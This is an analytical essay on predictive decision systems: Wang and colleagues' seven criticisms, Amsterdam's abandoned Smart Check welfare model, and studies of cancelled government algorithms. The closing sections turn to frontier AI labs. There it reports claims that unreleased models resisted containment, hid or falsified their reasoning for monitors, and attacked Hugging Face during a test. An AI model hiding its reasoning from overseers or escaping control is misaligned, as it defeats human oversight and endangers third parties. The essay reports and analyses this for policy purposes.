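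A college uses predictive optimization if it trains a model to forecast each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best forecasts. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, because people wrote that rule. Neither does using a model trained on admissions officers' past decisions, because it copies their judgment. Software for choosing which districts police patrol also falls outside the definition, because it makes no decisions about individuals.

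From 387 articles, reports and web pages, Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples and chose eight that were widely used and had serious consequences:

| System | What it should predict | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing a court date | Release and bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
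| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Continued enrollment or graduation, depending on the school | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Someone's assessment that the risk was high | Whether to request a welfare check |
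| Impact Pro | Medical risk | Health costs | Place in a care program |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

Facebook's system fits awkwardly because its label is a human assessment rather than a later event. Impact Pro is the health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs.

### Seven objections

Wang and colleagues make seven criticisms, which they think no technical fix can fully answer:

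1. A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but extra tutoring won't keep her there if she is moving to another city. Decisions can also change the outcome, since higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.
2. The label is a proxy. An employer can count a salesperson's sales, but not the customers who stay away because the salesperson was rude.
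3. The training data come from different people. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data. Courts there detain too many people as a result.
4. People's lives are hard to predict. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
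5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the model to equalize one kind of error leaves another kind unequal.
6. Proper appeals eat into the savings that developers advertise.
7. People adapt. A proposed American scoring system would have given kidneys to patients partly according to how long they would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had an advantage, so the system would have weakened the incentive to look after them.

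The fifth criticism rests on arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who will reoffend, c the share of those people whom a tool flags, and w the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of harmless people whom it flags is then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [w / (1 − w)] × c

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and a quarter of its flags are wrong. If half of the first group will reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them and 100 people who will not, a false positive rate of 100 in 500, or 20%. If a fifth of the second group will reoffend, it flags 120 of them and 40 people who will not, a rate of 40 in 800, or 5%. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although flags are equally reliable in both. Equalizing the false positive rates would mean making flags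 less reliable for one group or catching a smaller share of its reoffenders.

Wang and colleagues report evidence that every criticism applies to every system, a total of 56 combinations. In 22 of them, earlier research had shown the problem in the system itself. In the other 34, including all those for Velogica, the evidence is partial and comes from either a similar system or the paper's own analysis. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the gaps in the evidence to secretive developers. That is plausible, but a lack of information about a fault does not show that the fault exists.

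### The burden of proof

Critics now usually have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues want developers and the organizations that deploy their systems to show beforehand how they avoid each of the seven problems, and they provide 27 questions to guide this. The presumption against deploying a system can be overcome, and the justification required depends on the stakes. It is acceptable for a travel agency to predict who is about to take a vacation and send those people advertisements. A system needs a stronger justification if a government runs it, if people cannot go elsewhere, if the consequences are severe, or if it imposes a burden such as jail instead of offering an opportunity.

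The obvious objection to not automating is that people must then make the decisions, and they may do it worse. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and often biased. But they judge a system mainly by whether it is as accurate, fair and efficient as its developer claims. A system could fall short of those claims and still do less harm than the officials it replaced.

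In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) instead call for comparing a tool with the decisions an organization would make without it. They report mixed results. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising that relied on students' data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropouts seems to have had little or no effect. A widely used tool from the company Epic missed 67% of hospital patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Fewer patients died after hospitals introduced another sepsis system, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

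The Georgia State trial shows that a system built on predictions can help people, so the seven criticisms are not enough to decide a case on their own. They are more convincing as a reason to require evidence from the developer, who should also have to show that the system does better than other alternatives, not only a biased official. Wang and colleagues point out that well-designed formulas that a person can calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also suggest partial lotteries, eligibility rules based on broad categories, and increasing the supply of the scarce resource. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do other serious harm.

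### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center, is MIT Technology Review's account of its joint investigation of the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

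Smart Check only partly fits the definition of predictive optimization, because it looked for errors in applications that people had already submitted. Most of the seven criticisms still apply to it. Its label came from 3,400 past investigations, whose conclusions partly reflected the investigators' judgment.

The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. It consulted its data protection officer, a data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It entered the model in a public register. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before they automate.

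The city's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some of the variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, though Smart Check screened for all incorrect applications, not just fraudulent ones. The city went ahead anyway, so the people affected could influence the model's design but not the decision to have one.

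### Four ways to count wrongful suspicion

The city wanted the same share of applicants in each group to face a needless investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
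| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row shows the city's measure, on which non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse. But the last row shows that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The rows conflict because the two groups' applications had different rates of recorded errors. The figures imply that the label marked about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones as deserving investigation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of that difference would be label bias.

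The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

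To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases deserved investigation. If each of those 60 non-Western cases counts as 5/6 and each of the other 40 as 5/4, both groups add up to 50. Swapping the two weights for the Western cases also gives 50 and 50. Nationality then no longer predicts whether a case in the training data deserved investigation, so the model is less likely to penalize characteristics that are common among foreigners.

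After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applicants. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

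Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the cause of the reversed bias is unclear. Chance may partly explain it. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

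Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. This uncertainty counted against the model because the city wanted proof that it did not discriminate. If the burden had been on critics to prove bias, the city might have kept using it. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months for testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

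Applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, sees returning to them as a decision with its own drawbacks. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The objection is strong, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. But it does not justify using Smart Check, which increased investigations without finding errors much more reliably.

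Accounts of the pilot differ, so it is less certain how well it compared the model with the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare their biases directly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, proposed using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

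### Why organizations abandon systems

Amsterdam stopped early by the usual standard. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Only three were still in development and nine had just finished a pilot, while 31 were already in use. The other 18 were preventive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. These were the most common reasons, and a system could have several:

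| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Governments were more than twice as likely to act on doubts about whether a system worked as on their own concerns about privacy or fairness. A critic who can show that a system does not work may therefore have more success than one who shows only that it is unfair. That is a reason to question New York's hiring audits, which do not test whether a tool picks good employees. Redden and colleagues found their cases through experts and published sources, so they probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly. They also had no count of the systems that stayed in use.

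*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against particular systems, 24 of which led someone to abandon the system. Campaigns typically began when people discovered that a system existed or did harm. Critics then gathered evidence and publicized it, and the system's owner responded. Publicity could work quickly. Oregon spent four years on a pilot of a child welfare model, then decided to end it two weeks after the Associated Press criticized a similar tool.

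Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop using them. Courts and regulators could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement that restored their clients' original budgets. Most owners, however, left past decisions in place and paid no compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others.

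Several Dutch cities have also stopped using older systems for detecting welfare fraud. Rotterdam suspended one after Lighthouse Reports found in 2023 that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The Fraud Scorecard, which Amsterdam and Leiden had used, assessed applicants partly by gender and neighbourhood and has been discontinued.

### Keeping a model inside the company

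AI developers now face a similar decision about their most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story from November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

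The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are or check the tests. Neither company disputed the account in its reply, as Mills reports it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

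The attack on Hugging Face supports that last point. Unreleased models carried it out during a test, so a rule that applied only at release could not have prevented it. The available decisions protect against different things:

| Decision | What it can prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train the model | Accidents in its training, testing and use | Risks from existing models and other developers |
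| Train it but keep it internal | Misuse by customers and accidents in their systems | Accidents in tests and in the company's own work, and theft |
| Release it only for certain tasks | Some misuse and some unfamiliar situations | All the internal risks, and users who get around the limits |

Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. This would preserve some of the benefits, and the work of a product limited to mathematics is easier to check because a computer can verify many proofs. Gebru and Torres's advice to build systems for defined tasks goes further, since a restricted product may still run on a model that can do almost anything. A company that keeps its best model for itself also decides who benefits from it, which will not reassure people whose main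 worry is concentrated power.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

Amsterdam can give up a welfare fraud model without losing applicants to a rival city. An AI developer that stops training may lose customers and staff to companies that continue, and the risk of a serious accident may hardly fall. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident this year. The chance of at least one accident is 41%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to 34%.

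Some AI research leaders at these companies have therefore asked for joint limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed limits for the whole industry. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these limits would use perplexity as a shared measure.

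Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that actually comes next, and

loss = average of −log(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower numbers are better. Under the proposal, each company would commit not to go beyond a given limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before it builds a more capable model.

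Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also discusses drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. A limit would also need other measurements and a way to check that everyone complied.

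### What a developer would have to show

The burden of proof carries over well to AI models. Wang and colleagues' reasons for demanding more from some systems apply especially strongly to the most capable models, even though a chatbot does not fit their definition. The possible harm is severe, and the people at risk may have had no choice, just as Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

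Meeting that burden is harder for a developer than for a city. Amsterdam could try its model on old applications without affecting anyone, and investigators could check the results. A developer's tests can themselves cause harm, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in actual use. The developer also needs some of the evidence before training, when there is no model to test. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how capable a model will be after the first stage of training. That forecast would help a developer decide what security to have in place, but it would not show how the model will behave.

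The fallback also differs, since a developer's closest equivalent to Amsterdam's caseworkers is its previous model, whose faults are at least better known. The developer can keep selling that model while it investigates the new one, which makes withholding a release much easier than it sounds, provided that competitors also hold back or customers can wait. A developer that demanded proof of perfect safety would never release anything, so the fair comparison is between the new model and what people would otherwise use, including a rival's model. But that comparison can't justify training a model the developer can't contain.

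Outsiders also cannot object to a model they don't know about. The campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied began with a discovery, and the public cannot discover an unreleased model unless someone discloses it or it causes an incident. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses this by reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company would still make the decision. In Amsterdam, the official who stopped Smart Check had to explain his decision to an elected council. Several employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and those executives have no comparable duty to explain to the public why they kept training a model.
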